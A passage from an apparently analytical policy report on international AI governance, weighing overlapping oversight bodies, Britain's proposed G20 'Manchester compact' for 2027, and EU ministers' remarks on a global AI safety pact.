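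Defenders of overlapping bodies reply that if one fails, the others can continue. When Russia blocked new export controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement, for example, other members could turn to national controls. The 2021 international agreement on a minimum corporate tax rate of 15% is an example of the danger of such a failure. According to IPS Journal, the effort unravelled after President Trump withdrew the United States.

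Several bodies can be more likely to get a warning out in time than one more reliable body, but they can lose this advantage if they all depend on the same source. Suppose three bodies each have a 40% chance of getting a warning out in time. If they fail independently, at least one will succeed 78% of the time, which is better than a single body with a 60% chance. But suppose all three depend on the same government for information, and it shares nothing half the time. When it does share, each body independently succeeds 80% of the time. Each still has a 40% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now just under 50%, which is worse than the single body.

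Most of the bodies in this section would depend on American companies, and many would also depend on the American government. Another forum therefore adds less protection than it seems to, unless it brings a new source of information, such as a testing institute with its own access to models.

Extra bodies are also more useful for issuing warnings than for setting limits, because a duplicate warning wastes only a little of a country's time, while a developer that faces two different limits can argue for the looser one. Overlapping bodies would do less harm if they used the same definitions and test methods, which the testing network could provide without deciding which political forum should be in charge.

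### The plans for 2027

Britain wants to use the G20 next. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the group to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at its summit in November 2027, WSOC-TV reported. He proposed that humans control AI and be able to step in, that developers be transparent with governments and the public, that independent experts provide oversight, and that the technology be kept from "bad actors". Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, supports the plan and wants more international testing and access to the latest American models, according to Mediafax's *Șeful Băncii Angliei, avertisment cu privire la Inteligența Artificială*.

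The G20 has an advantage over the Call for Control and the Paris declaration because both the United States and China belong to it. U.S. membership is also the main obstacle to the compact, because the G20 works by consensus and Trump rejects international guardrails. Unless he changes his mind, the compact will become another open text for willing members. All four guardrails are broad enough for both countries to accept on paper, since each government could decide for itself what counts as human control or an independent expert.

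The date is also a problem because the compact would arrive in the same month as the deadline Guterres set in Bridgetown for a UN framework, so officials may spend 2027 negotiating two similar texts at once. And according to Burnham, Britain's AI Security Institute believes AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it.

European ministers are considering another international agreement. At a meeting in Brussels on 1 December, Hungary's technology minister said the EU should take a common position and start work on one, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which relays Politico's reporting. Hungary had already proposed placing outside evaluators inside leading laboratories. France's digital minister wanted Europe to help shape the rules, and Estonia's stressed AI-enabled propaganda and autonomous weapons. Germany's minister was more concerned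 with helping Europe catch up with the leading developers.

These were remarks by individual ministers, and the report does not mention a joint decision, a draft or a date. The EU could write a stronger first draft than most groups because it already has binding rules for the most capable models. But its executive, the European Commission, supports the Call for Control, so the ministers would have to decide whether to build on that text or write a competing one.
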